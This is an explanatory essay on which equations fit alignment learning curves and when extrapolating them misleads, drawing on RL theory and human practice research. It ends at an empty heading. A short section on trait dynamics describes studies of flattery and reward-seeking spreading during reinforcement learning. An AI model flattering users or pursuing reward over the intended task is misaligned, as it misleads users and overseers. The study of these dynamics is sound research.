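# Which functional forms fit alignment learning curves, and when extrapolating them misleads

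## What an alignment learning curve measures and which shapes have been proposed

An alignment learning curve is a graph of how a language model's behaviour changes while its developers train it to act as they intend. The horizontal axis shows the amount of training, and the vertical axis shows a measure of the behaviour, such as the percentage of harmful requests that the model answers. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) traces learning curves to 1885, when Hermann Ebbinghaus counted how many repetitions it took to memorise strings of meaningless syllables. Researchers now fit equations to such curves to describe past training and to forecast the effect of further training. A forecast depends heavily on the functional form, which is the family of equations chosen before fitting, because forms that give the same values at every measured point can give very different values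 beyond them.

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and the training that follows is called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference fine-tuning, people or other models compare pairs of answers, a reward model typically learns from those comparisons to score new answers, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for instance against the known solution to a mathematics problem. Where no answer key exists, a language model can grade answers against a written list of criteria, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls rubric-based reward. Safety was an early use of preference training,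 but much of the best evidence on the shape of learning curves comes from automatically checked mathematics, and a shape found in one may not carry over to the other.

### The two axes

The simplest horizontal axis is the number of training steps, or updates to the model's weights. Other options are the number of examples, the number of comparisons between answers, and compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, plot hours of processor time. Their runs pass over the same mathematics problems several times, so more compute there does not mean more data. Viering and Loog would call such a plot a training curve, because they reserve "learning curve" for performance on new cases against the size of the training set. Most of the alignment literature uses "learning curve" for both, and so does this text.

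Preference training has a further axis, KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. One can estimate it by sampling answers from the trained model and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for each answer to the starting model's. It is zero if the two models behave identically. KL divergence results from training but doesn't measure how much training was done, and different methods produce very different amounts of it.

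Reasoning studies usually plot a pass rate on the vertical axis. Khatri and colleagues average it across 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. Preference studies plot reward, and experimenters distinguish the proxy reward, the learned score that training optimises, from the gold reward, the score they treat as the truth. Methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model have no such score to plot, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to a reference answer.

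Safety studies count refusals, harmful answers or successful attacks. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measures how often a model agrees with a persona's stated view, picks the false answer to a question, or picks a risky option such as seeking power. A rising refusal rate is an improvement only if the requests are harmful, since a model can also refuse harmless ones. Lambert gives the example of Claude 2.1 refusing to explain how to kill Python processes on a server.

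Calling a curve exponential or power-law is meaningful only if both axes are specified. Novikov (2026) makes this point about the horizontal axis in particular in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*. For example, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of KL divergence, until it reaches a limit set by the amount of preference data. That limit grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain requires four times the KL divergence, but doubling the limit requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million.

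Training steps are a third choice of horizontal axis, and they change the curve's shape again. In the reinforcement learning runs in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty for moving away from the starting model. A gain proportional to the square root of KL divergence, which bends visibly when plotted against KL divergence, is then roughly a straight line when plotted against steps.

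In safety work, the unit used to measure training can reverse a conclusion. Canale reanalysed public data on text classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, to find how much training brings the attack success rate under 10%. Larger classifiers needed fewer examples (the number scaled as model size to the power −0.42) but more compute (size to the power 0.60), because each round of training takes more compute on a larger model.

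The choice of vertical axis matters as much. In *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), the harmfulness score of a model learning a user's task has already fallen to 3.50 with 20 safety examples and stays flat up to 200. In *LoX* (2025), the attack success rate is 33% with 22,500 safety examples and 15% with 65,600, so the curve is still falling. These results are compatible because the studies measure different things. The first study mixes safety examples into the user's fine-tuning, while the second finishes safety training, fine-tunes the model on something else and then measures how much protection remains. The claim that safety training saturates after a few dozen examples would therefore be true only for the first measure.

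### Four equations

Here x is the amount of training, y is the measure, y₀ is its value before training, and A is the asymptote, the level that the curve approaches as training continues without limit. For a failure rate, the asymptote is called the floor.

The exponential form is

y = A + (y₀ − A) · e^(−γx)

where γ is the rate of learning. Each equal addition of training removes the same fraction of the remaining gap to the asymptote. If the first 1,000 examples halve the gap, the next 1,000 halve it again.

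The power law is

y = A + D / x^B

where D is the gap at one unit of training and B is the exponent, which sets how fast the gap closes. (For a measure that rises, D is negative.) Each equal multiplication of training removes the same fraction of the gap. With B = 1, doubling the training halves the gap; with B = 0.1, doubling it removes only about 7%. The formula has no value at x = 0, so researchers either start the fit at some later point or add a constant to x.

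The log-linear form is

y = a + b · ln x

where a is the value at one unit of training and b is the slope. Every doubling of training adds the same amount, 0.69 × b, and there is no asymptote.

The log-sigmoid form, in the version that Khatri and colleagues fit to mathematics pass rates, is

y = y₀ + (A − y₀) / (1 + (x_mid / x)^B)

where x_mid is the midpoint, the amount of training that delivers half of the total gain, and B is the steepness. Against the logarithm of training the curve is S-shaped: slow, then fast, then slow again.

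These forms overlap. Khatri and colleagues show that far beyond the midpoint the log-sigmoid turns into a power law with the same A and B. Around the midpoint it is nearly a straight line against ln x, with slope B(A − y₀)/4. The same training run can therefore look log-linear if the fitting window (the range of training the points come from) covers its middle, and like a power law if the window covers its end.

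The list is also far from complete. Viering and Loog tabulate 14 equations from studies of machine learning and conclude that no universal one exists. Different S-shaped equations can also fit almost equally well. *EdgeBench* (2026), a ByteDance study of AI agents improving during tasks of 12 hours or more, compares four of them on average scores out of 100. Their typical errors are 0.390 to 0.404 points, compared with 0.717 for the log-linear form. This is good evidence for some saturating curve but very weak evidence for the log-sigmoid in particular. The study also covers agents working on a task, not post-training.

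"Power law" can be confusing because some authors also use it for a quantity that grows as a power of training, a · x^k, with no ceiling. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) compares that form with a saturating exponential on a reasoning measure in four training runs. The saturating form fits better in all four, but the paper notes that it approaches the power law when one of its constants grows large, so it could hardly have fit the points worse, and only the size of its advantage is informative.

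Some curves rise and then fall, as gold reward does in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and none of the four equations above can produce that shape. A good fit also doesn't show how a model learns, because averaging many exponential curves can alone produce a power law.

### Three points and two forecasts

An invented example shows what is at stake. A developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests. Before safety training the model answers 40% of them, after 1,000 safety examples 20%, and after 3,000 examples 10%. With x in thousands of examples, two curves pass through all three points:

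- a power law with a floor of zero, y = 0.40 / (1 + x)
- an exponential with a floor of 8.45%, y = 0.0845 + 0.3155 × 0.366^x

| Safety examples | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 20% |
| 3,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 6.67% | 8.66% |
| 7,000 | 5.00% | 8.48% |
| 31,000 | 1.25% | 8.45% |

The developer now has to decide whether to buy 28,000 more examples. If the power law is right, the purchase would reduce the number of harmful requests the model answers from 1,000 to 125 out of every 10,000. If the exponential is right, the number would fall only to 845, and about 87% of that improvement would come from the first 2,000 new examples. In that case, the money would be better spent on a different kind of data or a different training method, which might lower the floor.

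A developer who wrongly trusts the exponential misses an available improvement, whereas one who wrongly trusts the power law wastes most of the purchase. In the second case, if nobody tests the model again before release, users also see nearly seven times as many harmful answers as forecast.

Canale's safety measurements use such curves in reverse, to estimate how much training a model needs to reach a fixed target. The power law and the exponential disagree more sharply here. For a target of 5%, the power law gives 7,000 examples, while the exponential never reaches the target because its floor is above 5%.

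The three points fit both curves equally well, and they fit others too. A power law with an offset of 2,000 examples instead of 1,000, and with its exponent and floor adjusted, passes through the same points and forecasts about 4.7%. As the offset grows, the forecast climbs towards the exponential's 8.45%. The same curve can also belong to two families, since 0.40 / (1 + x) is exactly a log-sigmoid with a midpoint of 1,000 examples, a steepness of 1 and a floor of zero. The developer therefore needs to know where the floor is and how fast the curve approaches it, and can find out fairly easily with more data. At 7,000 examples the two original forecasts differ by about 3.5 percentage points. A test with 1,000 harmful requests has a standard error below one point at these rates, which is small enough to tell the forecasts apart, but a test with 100 requests could easily miss the difference.

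### Limits, thresholds and scales

A log-linear curve through the same data does worse. It cannot include the point at zero training, since zero has no logarithm. Fitted to the other two points, it reaches 0% at 9,000 examples and predicts that the model will answer −11% of harmful requests at 31,000. A rate must stay between 0% and 100%, so any form that rises or falls without limit will eventually predict impossible values. Viering and Loog make this objection to logarithmic fits in general. Such fits can still be useful inside the fitting window, where a straight line may describe the middle of a saturating curve quite well, but they cannot describe where training ends up.

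Pass/fail scoring can create an S-shape that the underlying change does not have. Suppose a judge rates the severity of each harmful answer from 0 to 10, and the average falls exponentially, from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1, with each extra 1,000 examples. Individual scores are normally distributed around the average with a standard deviation of 1, and answers scoring above 3 count as harmful. The harmful-answer rate then goes from nearly 100% to 84%, then 16%, then 2%. Average severity falls most over the first 1,000 examples, while the rate falls most over the second 1,000. Novikov describes this effect for exponential curves in general, and notes that a threshold metric has likewise made some abilities of language models seem to appear suddenly. *EdgeBench* similarly notes that task difficulty and scoring rules shape any benchmark curve.

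A change of scale can do the same without any threshold. An attacker may care less about the harmful-answer rate than about the average number of attempts needed to get one harmful answer, which is one divided by the rate if attempts are independent. In the invented example, the power law becomes a straight line on this scale, rising from 2.5 attempts to 80 at 31,000 examples. The exponential becomes an S-shaped logistic curve that flattens just below 12. Another common scale is odds, meaning passes divided by failures. If a pass rate follows a log-sigmoid from 0% to 100%, the odds of passing grow as a pure power of the amount of training.

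How a score is recorded can also rule out certain curve shapes. *EdgeBench* plots the best score an agent has reached so far, so its curves cannot fall, even if the agent's later work is worse.

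## Theory: what makes a curve exponential, power-law or sigmoidal

The classic learning curves come from three growth equations. Each equation gives the speed of learning, dL/dt, as a function of L, the fraction learned, which is 0 before any learning and 1 when nothing remains to learn. Solving the equation gives the learning curve, L as a function of t, the amount of training.

### Three growth equations

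Suppose first that the speed is proportional to what remains to learn:

dL/dt = γ(1 − L)

A learner who starts from zero then has a gap of e^(−γt), which is the exponential form.

If the speed also depends on what the learner already knows, the equation becomes

dL/dt = μL(1 − L)

and the solution is the logistic curve. The odds, L/(1 − L), grow by the same factor with each unit of training. Learning is slow at the start because L is small, fastest at 50%, and slow again at the end. Near the top L is almost 1, so the equation is nearly the exponential one and the tail is exponential too. The logistic curve is S-shaped against t itself, whereas the log-sigmoid form has the same S-shape against the logarithm of t, and its tail is a power law.

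A power law results if the speed drops faster than the gap does:

dL/dt = η(1 − L)^(1+a), with a above zero

If the gap starts at 1, then at time t it is (1 + aηt)^(−1/a), which is a power law with exponent 1/a. With a = 1 and η = 1, this is 1/(1 + t), the same shape as the power law in the invented refusal example. As a approaches zero, the curve approaches the exponential.

In practice, the curves differ in how much training it takes to halve the gap again. On the exponential curve, going from 50% to 75% takes as much training as going from 0% to 50%. On the power law with a = 1, it takes twice as much, and going from 75% to 87.5% takes four times as much.

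Novikov derives all three equations from a model in which a learner faces K equally frequent situations and has either mastered each one or not. If L is the fraction mastered, the next situation is unmastered with probability 1 − L, and the learner then has some chance of mastering it. If that chance is constant, the curve is exponential. If it rises in proportion to L, for example because earlier lessons help with later ones, the curve is logistic. If it falls as (1 − L)^a, for example because the learner masters the easy situations first, the curve is a power law.

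### How often each situation comes up

Novikov's main argument keeps the learner simple and varies its environment. The learner masters every situation the first time it comes up and never forgets it. If situation k has probability p_k, the chance that it has not come up in D examples is (1 − p_k)^D. The probability that the next case is an unmastered one is therefore

x(D) = Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^D

With K equally frequent situations this is (1 − 1/K)^D, which is very nearly e^(−D/K), an exponential. Many real collections of words, requests or faults are far from equally frequent and roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the frequency of the k-th most common situation is proportional to k^−(1+β). In that case the curve is a power law:

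x(D) ∝ D^(−β/(1+β))

A rough argument gives the exponent without integration. After D examples, the learner has probably seen every situation more frequent than 1/D, or roughly the D^(1/(1+β)) most common ones. The combined frequency of all situations rarer than rank r shrinks as r^(−β). Substituting D^(1/(1+β)) for r shows that the combined frequency of unseen situations shrinks roughly as D^(−β/(1+β)).

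The same learner produces different curves in the two environments. With 100 equally frequent situations, 37% of new cases are still unfamiliar after 100 examples, and 0.004% after 1,000. With a Zipf distribution and β = 1, 6.9% are unfamiliar after 100 examples, and 2.2% after 1,000. The Zipf learner improves faster at first because a few situations make up most of the cases, then much more slowly because the remaining situations rarely appear.

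The power law also depends on a long tail of rare situations. If the Zipf list stops at 1,000 entries, the curve bends away from the power law between 100,000 and a million examples and ends as an exponential, because by then the learner has only the last few entries left to encounter.

Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) derives the same exponent, β/(1 + β), in an attempt to explain why neural networks' errors fall as a power of the amount of data. Novikov calls the match exact and notes that the formula also comes out of research on debugging, assembly and repair work. The agreement shows that the mathematics is robust, but it is weak evidence about language models, because both derivations assume a learner that deals with discrete items one at a time. Novikov acknowledges that his model has no transfer between situations, no interference and no generalisation. A language model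 that learns to refuse one request for a weapon recipe will usually refuse similar requests it has never seen, so the "situations" would have to be clusters of requests, and nobody knows their frequencies in advance.

Novikov concludes that the shape of a learning curve mainly reflects the environment and only secondarily the learner. That is true of the frequency model, which assumes a fixed learner. But in his growth equations the environment is always uniform, and changing the learner alone can produce any of the three shapes. A more defensible conclusion is that a power law doesn't require a complicated learner.

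The developer also affects the curve's shape by choosing the training distribution. If the training set gives each of K situations an equal share, the unmastered fraction after D examples is (1 − 1/K)^D, whatever the deployment frequencies are. A balanced training set therefore turns Zipf's power law into an exponential. Balancing can hurt when there are few examples. In Novikov's example, four situations make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of deployment. After 2 training examples, a learner trained on those proportions handles 57.5% of cases on average, compared with 43.8% for one trained on equal shares. After 20 examples, the figures are 97.6% and 99.7%. For very small budgets, Novikov's optimal training mix leaves out the rarest situations, but his objective weights situations only by frequency, and in safety training a rare request may matter most.

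Forgetting gives the curve an asymptote below 100%. If the learner masters a new situation with probability w when it comes up, and loses a mastered one with probability u, then with equally frequent situations the learned fraction levels off at w/(w + u). With w = 0.9 and u = 0.1, that is 90%, however long training lasts. Novikov also proves that the learned fraction in this model can fall only if the learner forgets or the environment changes, so under the model's assumptions, a curve that peaks and declines is evidence of one or the other.

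The results above describe how error changes with the number of examples. When error is instead plotted against the number of optimisation steps, t, on a fixed dataset, the curve's shape depends on the loss function and the step size, also called the learning rate. Novikov summarises the standard results for gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights in the direction that reduces error fastest. If the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount, the error shrinks exponentially. Without that minimum, the guarantee weakens to a power law, 1/t. When each step uses a random sample of the data, a constant step size makes the error fall exponentially to a floor proportional to the step size, whereas a step size that shrinks as 1/t gives a 1/t curve with no floor. A safety curve may therefore flatten because of the learning rate rather than a limit of the data.

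### One prompt, two answers

Reinforcement learning can produce power laws without rare situations or a mixture of tasks. In a simple example, a model has one prompt and two possible answers, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. The model keeps a score for each answer and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The expected reward equals p, the probability of the good answer.

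Plain policy gradient changes the two scores in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. The derivative of p is p(1 − p) with respect to the good answer's score and −p(1 − p) with respect to the other, so the difference between the scores grows at a speed of 2p(1 − p). The effect of that difference on p itself contains another factor of p(1 − p). Multiplying them gives

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²

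When p is close to 1, the gap g = 1 − p obeys dg/dt ≈ −2g². This is the power-law growth equation with a = 1, so the gap shrinks as 1/(2t). When p is close to 0, it grows at a rate of about 2p², so a model that starts with a small probability p₀ of giving the good answer takes roughly 1/(2p₀) units of time to improve substantially.

Natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the answer probabilities, not the scores. This cancels one factor of p(1 − p). The score difference then grows at a constant speed, and

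dp/dt = p(1 − p)

which is the logistic equation, with its exponential tail. The table starts both methods at p = 1%.

| Probability of the good answer | Time with plain gradient | Time with natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 61 | 6.8 |
| 99% | 108 | 9.2 |
| 99.9% | 560 | 11.5 |

The units depend on the step size, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. With the plain gradient, going from 99% to 99.9% takes about four times as long as reaching 99%, whereas with the natural gradient it takes a quarter as long as reaching 99%. The prompt, reward and model are identical, so the difference in shape comes from the optimiser. We therefore can't infer the environment from the shape of a curve alone.

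Many developers use a method between these two called GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, scores each answer against the group's average, and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. For rewards of 0 and 1, that deviation is √(p(1 − p)) in a large group, so dividing by it leaves dp/dt proportional to [p(1 − p)]^1.5, and the gap closes like 1/t². This lasts only while a typical group contains some failures. In groups of 16, the average number of failures per group falls below one at about 94% success, and above about 96% most groups are all correct and provide no learning signal. The standard deviation of the remaining groups then stops shrinking, and the 1/t tail returns. Real training also differs from this calculation because of factors such as noisy gradients, limits on the size of each update, and optimisers that rescale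 every weight separately.

Growth in proportion to current size also appears in models with many possible answers. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a study of models that lose variety during reinforcement learning, derives an update in which an answer's probability changes by that probability times a growth term, plus noise from the choice of prompts and samples. The growth term depends on how much learning from the other sampled answers raises or lowers this answer's probability. The paper likens this update to the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, in which a type spreads in proportion to its present share and its advantage over the average. With two answers, one of which has a constant advantage over the other, the replicator equation is the logistic equation.

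The starting probability therefore strongly affects when a curve takes off. Halving a small p₀ doubles the wait under the plain gradient, but adds a fixed delay of 0.69 units under the natural gradient. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* lists "rich-get-richer dynamics" as one of its three main ideas.

The two-answer derivation can also apply outside mathematics. For example, the good answer could be a refusal and the bad one instructions for making a weapon. But the derivation assumes that the reward stays fixed and correctly identifies the good answer, which is a stronger assumption for a preference reward than for a mathematics answer key.

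### From strategies to the log-sigmoid

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the squared equation to a simplified model of reasoning. The model first picks one of M strategies, such as searching all cases or simplifying the algebra, and then produces an answer given that strategy. Both stages are softmax policies with fixed features, so training changes the weights on a prompt's features but not the features themselves. Each strategy is either valid or invalid for a given prompt.

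The scaling results assume a single training prompt and steps small enough to treat training as continuous. They also assume that the second stage has finished learning after some time T₀, so only the choice of strategy still changes. From then on, the valid strategies must all be as likely as each other, and so must the invalid ones. On test prompts, training must change which strategy the model picks but not how well it carries the strategy out. The test prompts must also overlap with the training prompt in a way that helps, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model must be very small.

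Under these assumptions, the policy reduces to one number, the probability p of choosing a valid strategy. Cheng and colleagues prove that dp/dt is proportional to [p(1 − p)]², where t is elapsed training time, a proxy for compute. When one of two strategies is valid, the constant of proportionality is the same as in the two-answer case.

The log-sigmoid comes from a slightly different growth equation. For a curve that runs from 0 to 1 with midpoint t_mid and steepness B, it is

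dL/dt = (B/t_mid) · L^(1−1/B) · (1 − L)^(1+1/B)

The log-sigmoid matches the squared equation near the top only if B is 1. But the exponent on L is then 0, while the squared equation has an exponent of 2, so the log-sigmoid can only approximate the exact solution.

The two main theorems show that, over a range of compute in which p rises from a to b, some log-sigmoid and some log-linear curve each stay within an error of order (b − a)² of the true benchmark score. Halving the width of the range therefore cuts the error bound to about a quarter. In the main text, the bounds are below 1% for ranges up to 30 percentage points wide. The appendix has a less favourable case, in which p goes from 65% to 95% and the test prompt overlaps fully with the training prompt. There the bounds are about 4.9 points for the log-sigmoid and 1.75 for the log-linear form, though neither form has the lower bound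 everywhere. The actual errors may be smaller than these bounds.

An error of order (b − a)² is also a weak requirement. Any smooth rising curve is nearly straight over a short enough interval, and for almost all such curves the error of a straight line shrinks with the square of the interval's width. The theorems therefore explain why both forms fit short stretches of a run, but they would hold for many other growth equations too, so their useful part is the size of the constants.

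A close fit to part of a curve does not guarantee accurate extrapolation. Suppose p follows the squared equation from a start of 10%, and we fit a log-sigmoid and a log-linear form to the stretch from 40% to 60%. We set the log-sigmoid's lower and upper levels to 0% and 100%, and make both forms pass through the two endpoints. Both then stay within one percentage point of the true curve over that stretch. After twice as much training as it takes to reach 60%, the true value is 92%, but the log-sigmoid predicts 93.5% and the log-linear form predicts 116%.

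The log-sigmoid greatly underpredicts failures further out, although it otherwise looks like the best form. At ten times the training, the true failure rate is 0.79%, but the log-sigmoid predicts 0.04%, which is too low by a factor of about 21. Its fitted steepness is 3.3 because the curve is steep in the middle, whereas the true curve ends with a steepness of 1. The resulting error would be less than one point on a mathematics score, but it would be serious for a rate of harmful answers.

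Cheng and colleagues caution against reading physical meaning into fitted constants. Even where the theorem holds, the fitted lower level need not equal the score before training, and the fitted asymptote need not equal the score the model would eventually reach. The steepness B alone does not give the slope at any particular point. Their theory also describes plain policy gradient, while their mathematics runs use GRPO, whose curve can have a different tail, as calculated above.

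### How the log-sigmoid ends

The power-law tail of the log-sigmoid follows from subtracting the curve from its asymptote. In the notation of the first section, the remaining gap is

A − y = (A − y₀) · (x_mid/x)^B / (1 + (x_mid/x)^B)

When x is much larger than x_mid, the denominator is close to 1, and

A − y ≈ (A − y₀) · x_mid^B / x^B

This is a power law with asymptote A and exponent B. The steeper the curve, the sooner the power law becomes accurate. At ten times the midpoint, it overstates the remaining gap by 1% if B = 2, by 10% if B = 1, and by 32% if B = 0.5. Data taken only from well past the midpoint therefore cannot be used to tell the two forms apart, but this doesn't matter for forecasting because both predict nearly the same later values. They differ over the early part of training, which the developer has already seen.

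In the model of Cheng and colleagues, the tail exponent varies across test prompts. Let c measure a test prompt's overlap with the training prompt. When training multiplies the odds of a valid strategy on the training prompt by 100, it multiplies the odds on the test prompt by 100^c, which is 10 if c = 0.5. The gap on the training prompt shrinks like 1/t, so the gap on the test prompt shrinks like 1/t^c. Two benchmarks can therefore show different exponents in the same run. A safety test whose prompts only loosely resemble the training prompts would improve more slowly, even if the model behaved almost perfectly in training.

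The penalty for moving away from the starting model also changes how the curve ends. With a penalty of strength β, the log-odds of a valid answer can rise by at most about 1/β. In the two-answer case, a model that starts at 10% valid answers levels off at about 86% if β = 0.25 and at 99.96% if β = 0.1. Cheng and colleagues prove that, for any fixed positive penalty, the final approach to this level is exponential. A long run with a small penalty could therefore look log-linear in the middle, follow a power law for a while and finish as an exponential, even though the same growth equation applies throughout.

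### Traits that spread with reward

Safety researchers often want the learning curve of a trait that the reward doesn't measure directly, such as flattery or attention to how the grader works. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Most arguments about why traits spread are still qualitative, and these measurements are meant to give researchers a shared way to compare and test them.

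*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which splits the change in a trait's average level into selection and transmission. Selection is the part caused by answers with the trait earning more or less reward than others and so becoming more or less common. Transmission is the part caused by changes in the trait level of a given answer.

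For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, selection alone gives a simple growth equation under replicator dynamics. If q is the share of answers with the trait, and d is the average reward of answers with the trait minus that of answers without it, then

dq/dt = d · q(1 − q)

A constant d would make the trait's curve logistic, but d usually changes because training removes the failures that created the difference. Suppose 5% of answers flatter the user, and 60% of those are correct, compared with 50% of the rest. Training on correctness makes correct answers more common without changing the mix among them. At the start, 5.9% of correct answers flatter the user, so the share of flattering answers rises from 5% to 5.9% and stops there. The curve has a real asymptote far below 100%, and its value depends on the starting model's outputs.

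Plain policy gradient can produce a different final policy. In the model of Cheng and colleagues, training with no penalty concentrates the policy on the valid strategies that were most likely at the start, whereas a very small penalty preserves the original proportions among the valid strategies that training favours. A setting that hardly affects the reward curve can therefore affect whether a minority trait survives.

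*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the selection part on mathematics. The researchers trained a model with GRPO on grade-school word problems for 20 steps and tracked its internal features, which they extracted with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. They held each answer's trait scores fixed, so that only selection could change the averages. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which the feature moved, but the size and path of the change differed between features. The features also levelled off early, while correctness continued to improve. The Price equation described the changes accurately. This is useful evidence about selection over a short run on reasoning, but 20 steps of data on internal features are weak evidence about the long-run curve of a safety behaviour.

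A power law can also describe the conditions under which training favours a trait. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training should favour reasoning about reward over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. In the model, more diverse training tasks can compensate for reward-seeking being rarer at the start, and the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on log-log axes. This power law relates the starting probability of reward-seeking to task diversity, so it doesn't give the shape of the trait's curve during a run.

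### One shape, several mechanisms

Suppose a developer finds that the rate of harmful answers falls as one over the square root of the amount of training. This curve could come from Zipf-distributed situations with β = 1, from equally frequent situations in which the chance of mastery falls as (1 − L)², or from a suitable mixture of exponential curves. Novikov considers it a methodological mistake to infer a learner's inner structure from such a curve, and adds that even exponential and power-law curves can be clearly told apart only over a wide range of training.

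Experiments that change one cause at a time can show why a curve has its shape, which curve-fitting cannot. If the power law arises because some situations are rare, training on equal shares of each situation should make the curve exponential. If the situations were already equally frequent and the ones learned later are harder, rebalancing should change nothing. A tail caused by the softmax should change when the optimiser changes, even with the same prompts, and a floor caused by a constant step size should drop when the learning rate is lowered.

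## Human practice data: averaging over learners

People get faster at most tasks with practice, improving most at first and then less and less. Psychologists usually measure this by response time, the time a person takes to answer or complete a movement. For decades they believed response times followed one equation, the power law of practice, but much of the evidence for it came from data averaged over people.

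From the 1920s onwards, researchers mostly averaged their data over participants, and they consistently favoured a power law. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom compared the power law with an exponential in 15 experiments on motor skills, perception, memory and problem solving. They averaged each data set over participants, and the power law fitted better in all 15. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) describes how psychologists then treated the equation as a law and built theories of skill around it. Instance theory, for example, derives the power law from a race between stored memories of earlier trials.

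On an exponential curve, each trial removes the same fraction of what is left to learn, but on a power law with exponent r, trial N removes about r/N of it. The hundredth trial therefore removes a tenth as large a share as the tenth did. Newell and Rosenbloom suggested that several learning processes run at different speeds, and that only the slow ones are still improving late in practice.

### One mean curve, many possible learners

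William Estes had warned in 1956 that a mean curve does not determine the individual curves behind it. In the invented refusal example, the power law was 0.40 / (1 + x), with x in thousands of safety examples. Suppose a laboratory trains many models and finds that their average harmful-answer rate follows this curve. At least three different populations would produce it:

- Every model follows 0.40 / (1 + x).
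- Every model's rate falls exponentially, but some fall faster than others.
- Every model stays at 40% until it drops suddenly to zero, and a share 1 / (1 + x) of the models have not yet dropped.

After 3,000 examples, the models answer an average of 10% of harmful requests, whether they all follow the power law or learn in sudden drops. In the first case, each model answers 10%. In the second, a quarter of them still answer 40% and the rest answer none. A developer who is about to release one of the models needs to know which case applies.

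Estes also worked out which forms keep their shape when averaged across learners. A form keeps its shape if the parameters that differ between learners enter the equation linearly. The log-linear form, a + b · ln x, is linear in both parameters, so the mean of many log-linear curves is log-linear. Exponential curves average to an exponential only if the learners share a rate γ, though they can differ in where they start and level off. Likewise, power laws average to a power law only if the learners share an exponent.

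### Fitting learners one at a time

In *The Power Law Repealed* (2000), Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted power and exponential functions to individual learners' data. Their 40 data sets contained 7,910 learning series from 475 subjects in 24 experiments. Each series was one person's response times in one condition, which was sometimes a single item. The exponential fitted better in every unaveraged data set, and averaging biased the comparison towards the power law. They concluded that psychologists should replace the power law with an exponential law of practice.

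The choice of form also changes what a fit predicts for an individual. Evans and colleagues give the example of one person learning a complex sequence of key presses. The exponential predicts that the person's median response time will level off at 1.71 seconds, while the power law predicts 0.11 seconds, which is implausibly fast. The power law also puts the median for the first trial too high, at 15.9 seconds, compared with 6.3 for the exponential.

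### How exponentials average to a power law

Murre and Chessa (2011), in *Power laws from individual differences in learning and forgetting*, proved that averaging alone can produce a power law. Take the population of models whose rates fall exponentially, and let model i answer a share 0.40 × e^(−rx) of harmful requests, where r is its own learning rate. Suppose the rates are spread over the population with density e^(−r), so that slow learners are common and fast ones rare. The average over the population is

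mean = 0.40 × ∫ e^(−rx) · e^(−r) dr = 0.40 × ∫ e^(−(1+x)r) dr = 0.40 / (1 + x)

where the integrals run from zero to infinity. This is exactly the power law of the opening example, although no model in the population follows it.

The average improvement slows down even though no individual model's proportional rate of improvement does. This happens because the fast learners soon have almost no failures left, so most of the remaining failures come from the slow learners. After 3,000 examples, the slowest 22% of models account for 63% of the remaining harmful answers. The median model halves its rate of harmful answers with every 1,000 examples, so after 7,000 examples it answers 0.3% of harmful requests, while the population average is 5%.

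Murre and Chessa's general result uses the gamma distribution, a flexible family with a shape parameter a and a scale parameter b. Its density is proportional to r^(a−1) · e^(−r/b), and e^(−r) is the case a = b = 1. Multiplying by e^(−rx) replaces 1/b in the exponent with 1/b + x, and the integral then gives

mean gap = (1 + bx)^(−a)

No other distribution of rates gives exactly this curve, because the average is the distribution's Laplace transform, and different distributions have different transforms. But others come close. Murre and Chessa show that rates spread evenly between zero and some maximum, or following the right half of a normal curve centred on zero, also produce a power law with exponent 1 after enough practice.

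A rough argument explains why such different distributions agree. After x units of training, a learner with a rate well above 1/x has almost no gap left, so the average gap depends on learners with rates below about 1/x. If the density of rates near zero is roughly constant, the share of these slow learners shrinks in proportion to 1/x, and so does the average gap. If instead every learner has at least some minimum rate, the average gap eventually falls at least as fast as an exponential with that rate. Real groups are also finite. In a group of 20 drawn from the density e^(−r), the slowest learner has a rate of about 0.05 on average, so well beyond 20,000 examples the group's curve typically follows its one or two slowest learners and bends away from the power law.

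The power law is still the right curve for forecasting the average of a large population like this one, but it does not describe how a typical learner improves, and it is not evidence that learning itself slows down.

### When the distortion is small

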